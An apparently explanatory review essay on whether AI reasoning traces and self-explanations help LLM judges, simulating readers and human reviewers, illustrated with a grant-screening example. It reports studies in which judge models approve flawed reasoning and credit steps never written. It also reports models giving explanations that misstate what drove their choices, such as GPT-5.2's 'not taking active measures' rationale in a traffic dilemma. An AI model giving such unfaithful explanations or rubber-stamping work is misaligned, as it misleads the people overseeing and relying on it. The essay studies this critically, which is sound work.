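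These results are worst when the judge is checking the best available model, which is when a judge is most useful. The foundation would presumably screen applications with the best model it can afford.

### Why the trace seems to help on easy mathematics

The results look much more encouraging on GSM8K. The smallest Qwen3 model solved 94.0% of the problems. When it judged its own solutions, it agreed with the answer key 75.2% of the time without seeing the reasoning trace and 94.6% of the time with it.

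Only 30 of the 500 answers were wrong, so a judge that passed every answer would score 94.0%. With the trace, Qwen3-8B came close to doing this, passing 99.0% of answers. It accepted 26 of the wrong answers with the trace, compared with 12 without it. Those extra errors lowered its agreement by less than three points, while rejecting fewer correct answers raised it by over 22 points.

MATH500 allows a cleaner comparison because Tu and colleagues also built a balanced version with 70 correct and 70 wrong answers. On the full set, where 84.8% of the answers were correct, the Qwen3-8B judge's agreement rose from 85.0% to 86.6% when it saw the trace. On the balanced set, its agreement fell from 67.9% to 57.9%. The larger Qwen3-14B fell from 80.0% to 56.4%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Of the six judges, only Llama 3.1 8B improved on the balanced set. GPT-4o fell from 95.7% to 90.0%,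 a difference of only eight verdicts out of 140.

A reasoning trace that makes a judge more willing to accept answers will raise its agreement with the correct labels when most answers are correct and lower it when most are wrong, even if the judge learns nothing from the reasoning. Anyone who reports that traces improve a judge should therefore also report how many of the answers were correct.

### Irrelevant and false sentences

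Tu and colleagues then altered the traces to find out what the judges responded to. They took Qwen3-8B's traces on Natural Questions and inserted four true but irrelevant sentences, such as one about how long the Earth takes to orbit the Sun. They call this a test of fluency, but the inserted sentences are fluent themselves and instead disrupt the connection between one sentence and the next. In other versions, they made some or all of the inserted facts false, for example by saying that the Earth orbits the Sun in 100 days.

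In this sample, 44.8% of the answers were correct. Qwen3-8B passed 91.0% of the answers when it saw the original trace. Adding four true but irrelevant sentences to the start of the trace lowered its pass rate to 61.0%. Making one of those sentences false lowered it further to 58.8%, and more false statements brought it to around 50%. GPT-4o's pass rate fell from 48.6% to 18.4% with the true sentences, and varied between about 8% and 23% with false ones, with no clear trend. Llama 3.1 8B's pass rate hardly changed and was at least 87% in every version.

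The same sentences had less effect at the end of the trace, where GPT-4o still passed 39.2% of the answers. Tu and colleagues compare this to how a human reader distrusts a whole argument because of an early mistake.

They conclude that fluency and factual accuracy both influence judges, which seems right. But a good judge would have ignored the inserted sentences, because none of them had any bearing on the answer. DeepSeek-V3.1 passed 24.4% of answers with the original trace and 1.0% with the true sentences at the start, so it rejected nearly every correct answer because of harmless remarks about the Earth and the oceans.

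### Judges from 2026

*A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of judges newer than GPT-4o (2024) and Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025). It asked 14 models, including Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.6 Luna, to assess answers to questions about images such as charts and medical scans. A smaller model, GPT-5.4 mini, had written 84 correct and 96 wrong answers. The judges saw each answer either alone, with the reasoning trace that had led to it, or with a post-hoc rationale.

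The judges rejected fewer answers, both wrong and correct, when they saw an explanation, and the post-hoc rationale and the trace had almost the same effect. On average, they rejected 42.4% of wrong answers without an explanation, 29.7% with the rationale and 28.6% with the trace. For correct answers, the rates were 23.3%, 12.6% and 11.7%.

Cai and colleagues separate two things that could have changed, using a method from psychology called signal detection theory. Let *h* be the share of correct answers that a judge accepts and *f* the share of wrong answers that it accepts. The judge's ability to tell them apart is

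*d*′ = *z*(*h*) − *z*(*f*),

and its threshold for accepting is

*c* = −½[*z*(*h*) + *z*(*f*)],

where *z* converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. A judge that accepts more of everything has a lower *c*, but its *d*′ need not change. With explanations, *c* fell by 0.39 to 0.45 on average, while *d*′ rose by less than 0.1, which is too little to distinguish from no change. The explanations made the judges more lenient without making them clearly better or worse at telling right from wrong. Overall accuracy fell by less than two points, so someone who looked only at accuracy would have missed the shift.

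Two further conditions show that the judges responded to the content. Generic text that could accompany any answer made them slightly stricter, and a trace from a different question made them much stricter. This fits what Tu and colleagues saw with irrelevant sentences. Judges become more lenient when the text supports the particular answer.

The contrast between weak and strong judges partly holds. The eight fairly small open models rejected about 20 points fewer wrong answers when they saw an explanation. Four of the six commercial models also rejected fewer, by 4 to 13 points, while Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.6 Luna rejected more. Explanations of any kind hardly changed Gemini's verdicts. Luna became better at telling right answers from wrong ones, but it too became more lenient on a separate set of images. On average, explanations still made judges more lenient when the judges were asked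 to reason before their verdict.

These judges could have checked the answer against the image, whereas a judge of factual questions has only its memory, so the two experiments aren't directly comparable. Nobody seems to have repeated the full comparison by Tu and colleagues using the most capable models of late 2026.

### What judges check when they read a trace

Recent experiments on mathematics help explain why a trace adds so little. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (Taşaltı, Hüdaverdi and Semedo, 2026) examined a benchmark score that counts a correct solution only if a judge also approves its reasoning. The researchers made small automatic edits to each of 720 correct solutions to exam and competition problems. Three judges, all of which reasoned before giving a verdict, then assessed every version. The table shows the percentage they accepted.

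| Edit to the solution | DeepSeek V4-Flash | Qwen3.6 | R1 distill (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93 | 98 | 90 |
| One wrong number in the middle of the trace | 93 | 98 | 92 |
| Last quarter of the trace removed | 85 | 92 | 87 |
| Wrong final answer, trace unchanged | 18 | 34 | 71 |
| Wrong final answer, with the trace altered to match | 25 | 54 | 62 |

A wrong number in the middle of the trace made no measurable difference, even though the instructions told the judges to concentrate on the reasoning. In the last row, the trace contains more errors than in the row above, too many to excuse as a typo, yet the two larger judges accepted more solutions. They seem to have checked mainly whether the trace and the answer agreed. A model that reasons its way to a wrong answer will usually pass that check.

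Stronger models do better but have the same weakness. Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026), in *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, had nine models grade solutions with correct answers but obviously faulty reasoning, such as shuffled steps or circular arguments. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 did best, recognising 83.4% as flawed, while GPT-5 recognised 51.6%, although all nine models could solve at least 94.7% of the problems themselves. People recognised 74.5% of the flawed solutions in an easier selection.

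The models often worked out the answer themselves and then looked for reasons to approve the solution. In one case, a solution used a "Principle of Quantifiable Equilibrium" to justify the answer of 20 trucks. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks and credited the student with an equation the student had never written. Sun and colleagues also took faulty solutions that four open models had approved and added one to the final answer, changing nothing else. This reversed between 50% and 87% of the verdicts. In *C2-Faith*, Mittal and Arike (2026) noticed a related habit in OpenAI's o4-mini. When it wrongly accepted an altered step, it tended to write that the step "directly follows" instead of checking it.

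Some of this leniency is reasonable. Sun and colleagues count a solution with a missing step as flawed, and all nine models did poorly on those. *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* (2026) reports that judges passed 78% to 99% of solutions from which a required calculation had been deleted, but notes that a judge can often infer the missing step. And if the task is to decide whether an answer is correct, a judge should accept a correct answer even if the argument for it is bad. Tu and colleagues make this point about their own experiment, and it suggests that the strong judges rejected some correct answers because they found real faults in the reasoning.

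A judge that can solve the problem doesn't need the trace, because it could compare its own answer with the one given. The trace matters more when the judge can't solve the problem, but then the judge may not be able to tell good steps from bad ones either. Zhou and colleagues found that on problems of medium difficulty, models that were better at solving the problems were also better at checking solutions. On the hardest problems, extra ability helped only above a certain threshold, and replacing a weak checker with GPT-4o sometimes hardly helped.

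## Does an explanation let its reader predict the model's other answers?

To decide what to change after a rejection, the literacy charity needs to know how the foundation's model would treat a different application. Researchers test whether explanations help with this by showing a reader a question, the model's answer and sometimes its explanation. The reader then predicts the model's answer to a slightly changed question. A model is *simulatable* to the extent that readers can predict its answers correctly.

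Suppose the reader sees the charity's application, the answer "reject" and the explanation that salaries exceed the grant by £10,000. The changed application asks for £70,000 and is otherwise identical, so the explanation suggests that the model will approve it. The explanation has helped the reader predict correctly if the model does approve it, but has misled the reader if the model rejects it too, perhaps because of the application's informal tone.

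Whether the model's answers are correct doesn't matter here. If the model rejects every literacy charity, a reader who predicts this gets full marks.

### What a good prediction reveals about faithfulness

A faithful explanation should usually let a reader predict what the model will answer when the factors it names change. If the reader can't, that is a reason to doubt the explanation. This test of faithfulness is indirect, but it needs only the model's answers.

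An explanation can help a reader predict the model's other answers without fully or accurately describing how the model reaches them. It may help because it contains useful facts about the task, whichever model wrote it. It may also leave out a factor that stays the same in all the changed questions. If debt and religion both influence a loan decision and the explanation mentions only debt, a reader will still predict well as long as only the debt changes.

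Researchers disagree about how serious such omissions are. A common test of faithfulness adds a hint to a question, such as a remark that a Stanford professor thinks the answer is A. If the model switches to A and its reasoning trace doesn't mention the professor, the trace counts as unfaithful. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, ran this test on three small models, and at least 80% of the traces failed. They then tested the failed traces in two other ways, by replacing the trace with an ellipsis to see whether the answer changed and by making the model unlearn individual steps. In some settings, more than half of the failed traces passed one of these tests, which suggests that they reflected part of how the model reached its answer.

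Zaman and Srivastava conclude that a trace can be incomplete without being unfaithful. When they sampled repeatedly, one model mentioned the professor in at least one of 16 traces nearly 90% of the time. Repeated sampling made little difference when the hint was in the question's metadata or formatting. And a reader normally gets a single explanation and can't tell what it leaves out.

### Measuring the gain

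A reader may predict well without any explanation, so researchers compare accuracy in two conditions. If *A*₀ is the share of correct predictions without the explanation and *A*₁ the share with it, the simulatability gain is

*A*₁ − *A*₀.

A reader who is already right 95% of the time can gain at most five points, however good the explanation is. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* therefore introduces the normalised simulatability gain (NSG), which divides the gain by the room left for improvement:

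NSG = (*A*₁ − *A*₀) / (1 − *A*₀).

If accuracy rises from 75% to 83%, the gain is 8 percentage points out of a possible 25, so the NSG is 8/25, or 0.32. The same gain from 50% would give an NSG of 0.16. An NSG of 1 means that every prediction is correct with the explanation, and a negative NSG means that the explanation makes predictions less accurate.

An NSG of 0.32 is a net figure. The explanation may have corrected 12 of every 100 predictions and made 4 others wrong.

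### Eighteen models on structured questions

The NSG study tested 18 models, the newest of which were commercial models from late 2025, on 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. In six of the datasets, the model read a short description of a person and made a yes-or-no prediction, such as whether a patient has heart disease or an employee will soon leave. The seventh contained moral dilemmas about traffic. Outside the moral dilemmas, the two descriptions in a pair came from real records and differed in at most two features. Using real records avoided the odd cases, such as medically impossible patients, that can result when researchers invent the changes.

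Five models acted as readers, and four of them were also among the 18. The table shows the readers' average results for some of the 18 models.

| Model explaining its answers | Accuracy without explanation (%) | Accuracy with explanation (%) | NSG (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7 | 69.5 | 11.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4 | 81.2 | 36.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5 | 82.1 | 34.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0 | 81.4 | 28.4 |
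| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6 | 79.7 | 28.4 |

The first two rows show the lowest and highest NSG in the study. Every model's explanations helped on average. Larger Qwen models wrote more useful explanations than smaller ones, but the commercial models showed no such trend, and a 4-billion-parameter Gemma model scored higher than all of them.

NSG varied widely between tasks. It was 42.8% for predicting diabetes and 6.0% for the moral dilemmas, where the explanations of all the Gemma models made predictions worse. One of these models had an NSG of −30.4%.

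GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should go straight on and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to go straight on, explaining that the numbers were equal and that it would follow "the principle of not taking active measures". When the men and women changed places, it chose to swerve into the men. A reader who believed the explanation would have predicted the opposite. A preference for sparing women would account for both choices, but the explanation didn't mention one. Claude Opus 4.5 behaved similarly on the same question. For the ten models with published figures, all five readers predicted wrongly in 5.8% to 15.1% of cases, despite having the explanation. The researchers call these explanations "highly misleading", which may be too strong because the count includes cases that the readers would have got wrong anyway.

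Each model answered each version of a question only once, so chance may have played a part in any single pair.

This randomness makes some errors unavoidable. The researchers estimated that a reader who knew Qwen3-32B's most likely answer to every question would reach an NSG of about 78%. With the model's explanations, readers reached 36%, so randomness accounts for only part of the shortfall.

### How much depends on the model explaining itself?

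To check whether any sensible explanation of the answer would have helped as much, the researchers replaced each explanation with one from a different family of models that had given the same answer. The models' own explanations had a higher average NSG in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points. The averages ranged from 30.2% to 35.9% for the models' own explanations and from 28.0% to 33.2% for the replacements.

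One pair of questions illustrates the advantage. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would soon leave. GPT-5.2 put most weight on how recently the employee had joined, while Claude cited a combination of low salary, junior position, age and education. In the second question, the employee had been there longer and was better educated, and the two models disagreed. All five readers predicted the model's second answer correctly from its own explanation and wrongly from the other model's.

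The researchers take the advantage as evidence that models know something about themselves that outsiders don't. The advantage was consistent enough that chance is an unlikely explanation. But the replacements produced roughly nine-tenths of the gain, so most of the gain didn't depend on that knowledge.

Part of this shared gain may come from correcting the readers' tendency to expect the answer to change too often. When the model kept its answer, readers without an explanation wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases, depending on the reader. With an explanation, this fell to between 12% and 20%. Any text that gives several reasons for an answer might make a reader less likely to expect a different one.

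Hong and Roth (2026), in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, found an even larger contribution from information about the task. They gave three small models a Wikipedia passage and a question about it, and GPT-5 mini then predicted each model's answer to another question about the same passage. Reasoning traces raised the share of exactly correct predictions by 18 to 24 points. For example, one question was when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded. Without the trace, GPT-5 mini predicted that the model would give a date. The trace included the observation that the passage mentioned an Office of Western Medicine but no Office of Eastern Medicine, and with it GPT-5 mini correctly predicted that the model would give no answer.

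That trace described the passage, and another model's trace could have included the same point. When Hong and Roth used a Llama model's traces to predict the other two models' answers, the gain still averaged 18.2 points, compared with 24.0 for Llama's own answers.

Post-hoc rationales added only 3 to 4 points in this experiment. On the structured questions, however, the explanations that Qwen models wrote for users helped more than their traces, which were over five times as long. This difference may come from the tasks. A trace about a passage can include facts needed to answer the next question, but a patient's description is short and the reader can already see all of it.

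Models can also predict another model's answers by doing the task themselves. In *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026) had language models predict how small classifiers would label texts such as biographies and film reviews. The classifier had mislabelled half of the test texts, so a language model that always gave the correct label would score 50%. On several datasets, the language models scored over 70% when they knew only the task and the label names, so they reproduced at least 40% of the classifier's mistakes. Explanations improved the predictions little, except where the labels were easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance.

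Neutral labels such as "Class_1" prevent this shortcut but create another. When Poché and colleagues used them, the best-scoring explanations revealed which original label each neutral name stood for, a form of label leakage. The readers were models with at most 15 billion parameters that didn't reason before answering, so stronger models might make better use of explanations. NSG subtracts the accuracy readers achieve without the explanation, but it still underrates a good explanation that readers ignore.

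### Explaining unexpected behaviour

Karvonen, Ong and colleagues reported a much less favourable experimental result in *Would This Change Your Answer?* (August 2026), which studied unexpected behaviour, including mistakes, in responses to real users' prompts. In one case, Gemma 3 27B was explaining a program with a function called randomNum, whose parameters were named "max" and "min". It said that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, but the function returns numbers from 2 to 11.

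To find the cause of such behaviour, Claude Opus 4.6 edited the prompt, collected new responses and measured how often the behaviour still occurred. Gemma made the mistake in 26 of 30 responses to the original prompt. When the parameters had the neutral names "a" and "b", it made the mistake in 1 of 30. The original names had evidently led Gemma to assume a range that the code didn't implement.

For each of these edits, a reader saw the conversation and the proposed edit, and predicted whether the edit would substantially change how often the behaviour occurred. In some conditions the reader also saw the model's own explanation of its behaviour. Two Qwen models, with 8 and 397 billion parameters, wrote the explanations, and five models, from Gemma 3 12B to Claude Opus 4.8, acted as readers. The explanations did not improve predictions over the conversation alone.

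Karvonen and colleagues then trained both Qwen models on tens of thousands of explanations from such investigations. These explanations named causes and cited the edits that supported them. The trained models' explanations helped the weakest readers but made the strongest ones less accurate. The models had learned to name specific causes confidently, but the causes were often wrong. A strong reader could already predict fairly well from the conversation and did worse when it relied on the wrong causes.

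In another test, the models judged whether people in online posts had behaved badly, after the user had stated an opinion. Before training, the smaller model almost never cited the user's opinion as a reason for its verdict. After training, it did so in 84% of the cases where the opinion had changed the verdict and in 82% of the cases where it had not. The larger model distinguished between these cases better after training, citing the opinion in 61% of the former and 31% of the latter.

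The study also gives some reason to doubt that models can predict their own behaviour better than outsiders can. Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B to predict the effects of edits on their own behaviour and on each other's. With the same training data, neither model predicted its own behaviour better than the other model predicted it. But both models were small and gave yes-or-no predictions, so written explanations from larger models might still reveal something about those models.

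### Why the two studies disagree

Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the kind of task, which seems the most likely reason. A patient's description contains perhaps ten facts. The explanation lists which facts counted, and the changed question alters one or two of the ten. A real conversation can run to hundreds of words, any of which might matter, and the explanation often doesn't address the part that was edited.

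Explaining a mistake may also be harder than explaining a judgement. If a model misinterprets the name "max" as the upper limit of a function, its explanation will probably cite the name as evidence for its answer. The model would have to detect the mistake before it could report that the name was misleading.

The way the researchers chose their cases probably widened the gap. Karvonen and colleagues looked for unexpected behaviour, and Claude had selected even the edits that turned out to have no effect as worth trying. The pairs of patients and employees, by contrast, only had to be similar.

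The choice of models is a less likely cause, because both studies tested Qwen3-8B. Its explanations had an NSG of 29% on the structured questions. Karvonen and colleagues switched off its reasoning mode, but in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, explanations from Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2 helped even when those models didn't reason first.

Stronger readers seem to gain less from explanations. On the structured questions, Gemini 3 Flash improved from 79.4% to 84.2%, and Qwen3-32B from 65.0% to 76.9%. Gemini's gain was also smaller relative to its room for improvement, with an NSG of about 23% compared with 34% for Qwen. But reader strength can't explain why the untrained models' explanations gave no gain in the August study, because the weaker readers didn't benefit either.

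A funding application has features of both tasks. Its budget table resembles a patient's description, while its letters and project plan are open text. The model's explanation would be more likely to help the charity if the model rejected the application because of a figure in the table than if it did so because it misread the council's letter.

### Do people gain as much as models?

In most of these experiments the readers were models, and people may use explanations differently. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, January 2026) tested both models and people as readers. GPT-4 answered yes-or-no questions that require some general knowledge. Asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley, for example, it answered no and explained that Oscars differ from pins in shape, weight and purpose. The reader then had to predict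 GPT-4's answer to a changed question, such as whether the Oscars could replace the pins if someone modified them to match a pin's size, shape and weight.

The 28 volunteers, all university students, predicted 61.4% of GPT-4's answers correctly without explanations and 63.4% with them. There were only about a hundred predictions for each of seven kinds of changed question, so a gain of two points could easily be chance. The volunteers also made their predictions without explanations first, so practice may have helped in the second round.

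Models appeared to gain far more than the volunteers. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 30 points and the stronger GPT-4.1 about 15, averaged over the three models whose answers they predicted. Much of this gain came from making predictions more often. The models could decline to predict, which counted as a wrong answer, while the volunteers had to guess. When GPT-3.5 Turbo did predict GPT-4's answer, it was right about 85% of the time with or without a reasoning trace.

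A rough correction is to assume the models would have been right half the time when they declined. The table applies this correction to the results with GPT-4's reasoning traces, averaged over the seven kinds of changed question. The volunteers' figures also include results with post-hoc rationales.

| Reader | Predictions attempted (%) | Accuracy, declining counted as wrong (%) | Accuracy, declining counted as a coin toss (%) |
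|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 52 → 85 | 44 → 74 | 68 → 81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 64 → 81 | 54 → 70 | 72 → 79 |
| Volunteers | 100 → 100 | 61 → 63 | 61 → 63 |

On this basis, GPT-3.5 Turbo gained about 13 points and GPT-4.1 about 7. Both still gained more than people did, but by a much smaller margin than in the original figures. The correction is crude because a model forced to guess might do better or worse than a coin toss, and the volunteers saw only a sample of the questions.

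A model's prediction also matched a volunteer's only about 60% of the time on the questions both answered, and explanations didn't raise that rate. A high NSG with model readers is therefore weak evidence that people would benefit as much.

The volunteers' confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale, far more than their accuracy did. Their written comments give some idea of why. Explanations helped when they stated a rule that applied to the changed question, but irrelevant details could also persuade volunteers. One volunteer read an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, and inferred that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous. Hong and Roth cite this as an example of a plausible explanation leading someone to abandon a correct prediction.

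## How is it measured whether an explanation helps a reviewer?

The programme officer must accept or reject the one answer in front of her, and doesn't need to predict the model's other answers. Researchers who study reviewers therefore count how often people accept right answers and how often they accept wrong ones, with and without an explanation.

### Four outcomes

Suppose the foundation's model answers "fund" or "reject" for 100 applications and gets 80 right. The officer sees only the answers, without explanations, and decides as follows:

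| | Officer accepts | Officer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Model right (80) | 64 | 16 |
| Model wrong (20) | 12 | 8 |

She makes the right decision in 72 cases, the 64 right answers she accepted and the 8 wrong ones she rejected. The usual measures come from the same table:

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with correct answers | right answers accepted ÷ all right answers | 64/80 = 80% |
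| Overreliance | wrong answers accepted ÷ all wrong answers | 12/20 = 60% |
| Error recovery | wrong answers replaced with the right one ÷ all wrong answers | 8/20 = 40% |
| False trust | wrong answers accepted ÷ all answers accepted | 12/76 = 16% |

Overreliance of 60% sounds much worse than false trust of 16%, though both describe the same 12 applications. False trust depends heavily on how often the model is wrong. This model is wrong 20% of the time, so an officer who accepted everything unread would have a false trust rate of only 20%. Error recovery and overreliance add up to 100% here only because there are two options.

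Researchers don't agree on when reliance becomes excessive. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) lists three criteria in use. One is that people accept the model's answers more often than the model is right. The officer's reliance isn't excessive by this criterion, since she accepts 76 answers and the model gets 80 right. Another is that people accept wrong answers at a higher rate than right ones, which she doesn't do either. Yet she accepts most of the model's wrong answers. The third criterion depends on what she would have decided without the model, which the table doesn't show.

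### How persuasion can look like help

Let *p* be the share of the model's answers that are right, *a* the share of right answers that the reviewer accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that she accepts. In a yes-or-no task, rejecting a wrong answer gives the right one, so her accuracy is

*pa* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *b*).

Now add an explanation that raises both *a* and *b* by the same amount, *d*. She gains *pd* from the right answers and loses (1 − *p*)*d* on the wrong ones, so her accuracy changes by

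*pd* − (1 − *p*)*d* = (2*p* − 1)*d*.

With *p* = 0.8 and *d* = 0.1, the officer's accuracy rises by 0.6 × 0.1, or 6 percentage points, from 72% to 78%. Of every 100 answers, she accepts 8 more right ones and 2 more wrong ones. If researchers reported only accuracy, the explanation would appear to be a solid improvement, although it made her more willing to accept any answer, right or wrong. With *p* = 0.5, the same explanation makes her accept 5 more right answers and 5 more wrong ones, and her accuracy doesn't change.

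*AI Reliance and Decision Quality* (Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues, 2025) derives the same slope, 2*p* − 1, for a reviewer who can't tell right answers from wrong ones at all. It also gives a hypothetical example in which opposite changes in behaviour lead to the same accuracy. A model is right 70% of the time, and reviewers accept half of its answers. One explanation lowers acceptance to 30% and another raises it to 90%. Both can raise accuracy from 50% to 60%, the first by making reviewers reject every wrong answer and the second by making them accept nearly everything.

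Real explanations may not raise acceptance of right and wrong answers equally. The officer rejects 40% of wrong answers but only 20% of right ones, so a persuasive text can reverse proportionally more rejections among the wrong ones. At *p* = 0.8, accuracy still rises unless acceptance of wrong answers rises at least four times as much as acceptance of right ones. If acceptance rises by 5 points for right answers and 15 for wrong ones, accuracy rises by one point even though the officer gets worse at telling right answers from wrong ones.

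Setting the model's accuracy to 50% removes this effect only in yes-or-no tasks. With more options, a reviewer who rejects a wrong answer may pick another wrong one, so accepting it lowers her accuracy less than it would in a yes-or-no task, and persuasion can raise her accuracy even at *p* = 0.5.

Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, observed almost exactly the pattern in the formula. They asked 240 people whether used-car prices were reasonable or too high. Everyone saw advice from GPT-5.1, which was right 75% of the time. Some also saw its explanation, and others saw one assessment based on the photographs and another based on the specifications, with or without explanations. The table gives percentages for three of the four groups, partly recalculated from the published outcomes.

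| | Advice only | Advice with explanation | Advice and both separate assessments, all explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right advice accepted | 68 | 72 | 77 |
| Wrong advice accepted | 56 | 60 | 65 |
| False trust | 22 | 22 | 22 |
| Correct decisions | 62 | 64 | 67 |

Acceptance rose by roughly 9 points from the first group to the last, for both right and wrong advice. The formula predicts that accuracy would rise by about 4.5 points, and it rose by 5.1. Mishra and colleagues conclude that the additions made people follow the advice more often without helping them spot mistakes. But only a quarter of the advice was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a small improvement in spotting mistakes.

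### What the reviewer would have done alone

When the officer accepts the model's wrong recommendation to reject an application, the model may have influenced her, or she may have been about to reject it anyway. Casolin, Salim and Newell (2024), in *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance*, point out that researchers can't tell which happened from a single decision made with the model's help. They also need the answer she gives without it.

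Suppose the officer had first judged the 100 applications alone and got 70 right.

| First answers | Applications | Officer switches to the model's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60 | no change needed |
| Only the model right | 20 | 4 |
| Only the officer right | 10 | 2 |
| Both wrong | 10 | no change needed |

The same officer still accepts 12 wrong answers, but she would have made 10 of those mistakes without the model, so it caused only two of them.

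This gives two measures. *Relative AI reliance* is how often the officer switches when only the model is right, here 4 in 20, or 20%. *Relative self-reliance* is how often she keeps her answer when only she is right, here 8 in 10, or 80%. Higher is better for both. Papers also define "overreliance" differently. *Adjust for Trust* (2025) looks only at cases where the person first disagreed with the model, and counts how often people switched to a wrong answer. By that definition the officer's overreliance is 2 in 10, or 20%, compared with 60% in the first table. Overreliance figures from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

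The final decisions can also be compared with different baselines. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes studies that test whether people decide better with the model than alone. The officer does, getting 72% right compared with 70% alone, and the persuasive explanation raised that to 78%. But the model alone gets 80% right, so the foundation would make fewer mistakes if nobody reviewed the model's answers. A much harder test is whether the person and the model together do better than either would alone. Mishra and colleagues cite a review of 106 experiments in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the person and the AI alone. Their own participants also scored below the 75% they would have reached by accepting all the advice.

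If a model is very accurate, a reviewer can't reject many of its answers without doing worse than the model. Schoeffer and colleagues show that if a model is right 90% of the time, a reviewer who accepts fewer than 80% of its answers can't match its accuracy, even if she catches every mistake, because she will have rejected too many right answers.

### Relying too little, or on the wrong answers

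Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, separate two reasons a reviewer might do worse than she could. She may follow the model too often or too rarely overall, or follow it about as often as she should but in the wrong cases. They define reliance using only the cases where the person and the model would answer differently, because when the two agree, following the model doesn't change the answer.

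The calculation needs four scores:

1. The baseline is the better of the person and the model alone, here 80.
2. The benchmark is the score of an ideal reviewer who makes the best possible choice between her own answer and the model's each time. If the applications contain enough information to settle every disagreement, that is 60 + 20 + 10 = 90.
3. The third score is the best that anyone could achieve while following the model exactly as often as the officer does. She follows it in 6 of the 30 disagreements. If it were right in all 6, she would score 60 + 6 + 10 = 76.
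4. Her actual score is 72.

The gap between 90 and 76 is the *reliance loss*, which comes from how often she follows the model. The gap between 76 and 72 is the *discrimination loss*, which comes from choosing the wrong cases. Guo and colleagues divide both by the 10 points between the baseline and the benchmark to get 1.4 and 0.4. The officer's main problem is that she ignores the model too often.

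A colleague follows the model in 20 of the 30 disagreements, and the model is right in 14 of them. He is right in 4 of the 10 where he keeps his own answer, so he scores 60 + 14 + 4 = 78. An ideal reviewer would also follow the model 20 times, so the colleague has no reliance loss, and his 12-point shortfall is all discrimination loss. Telling the first officer how accurate the model is might help her a lot, but the colleague already follows it often enough. He needs something that shows him which of its answers are wrong.

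This distinction changed the interpretation of an experiment by Bansal and colleagues (2021), in which people answered questions from the American law school entrance test with an AI's help. Bansal and colleagues suspected that explanations hadn't improved the results because they made people rely on the AI too much. Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data and found that people did rely on it somewhat too much, but that this hurt their performance very little. Most of the loss came from following the AI on the wrong questions.

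They also reanalysed an experiment by Lai and Tan (2019) on spotting fake hotel reviews. The AI was so much better than the participants that even an ideal reviewer would hardly have improved on it. No explanation could have produced a large gain over the AI alone, so the experiment was a poor test of whether people and AI do better together.

The framework assumes that the reviewer chooses between her own answer and the model's, which doesn't suit tasks such as setting the size of a grant. The benchmark is also hard to estimate. Each text usually occurs only once in the data, so an "ideal reviewer" fitted to that data predicts every outcome correctly. Guo and colleagues used this inflated benchmark in their main analysis and checked their conclusions with a more cautious version that groups similar cases. They add that a change meant to reduce one kind of loss will probably affect the other.

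Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) apply the same approach to explanations in a follow-up, *Explanations are a Means to an End*. They prove that an ideal reviewer who has the case and the model's answer, like an ideal second model, gains nothing from an explanation. They therefore propose first estimating how much anyone could gain by fully using the case information, then how much of that gain people miss on their own, and only then testing whether the explanation helps them. If people already use nearly all the information, a disappointing result is weak evidence about the explanation's quality.

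### What each design can hide

The simplest experiment randomly assigns people to groups that see different information. Kornowicz (2024), in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, had five groups estimate whether people earned more than the median income. One worked alone, one saw the model's estimate, one saw evidence for and against, one saw both the estimate and the evidence, and one could request the evidence. Comparing the first two groups shows the effect of the estimate, and comparing the second with the fourth shows what the evidence adds. Mishra and colleagues had no group without advice, so their experiment can't show whether the advice helped.

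Comparing groups shows how they differ on average, but not which decisions the model changed. It also requires many participants. With 60 people in each group, Mishra and colleagues could reliably detect a difference of about 6 points, but they could easily miss smaller effects, including most of those in their table.

In a step-by-step design, people answer alone, then see the model's answer and may change their own. This gives researchers the first answers that relative reliance requires. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies of appropriate reliance and found that 20 used this design, while only 4 showed the model's answer from the start. (Some did both.)

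Most reviewers at work see the model's answer immediately. Asking them to answer first makes them think about the case before the model can influence them, but may also make them reluctant to change their minds. Guo and colleagues found signs of this when they reanalysed an experiment in which people predicted whether defendants would be arrested again. Those who answered first followed the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it. Experiments that ask for a first answer may therefore underestimate how much people overrely on a model in ordinary use. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) notes that this design also can't reveal reliance when the first answer matches the model's.

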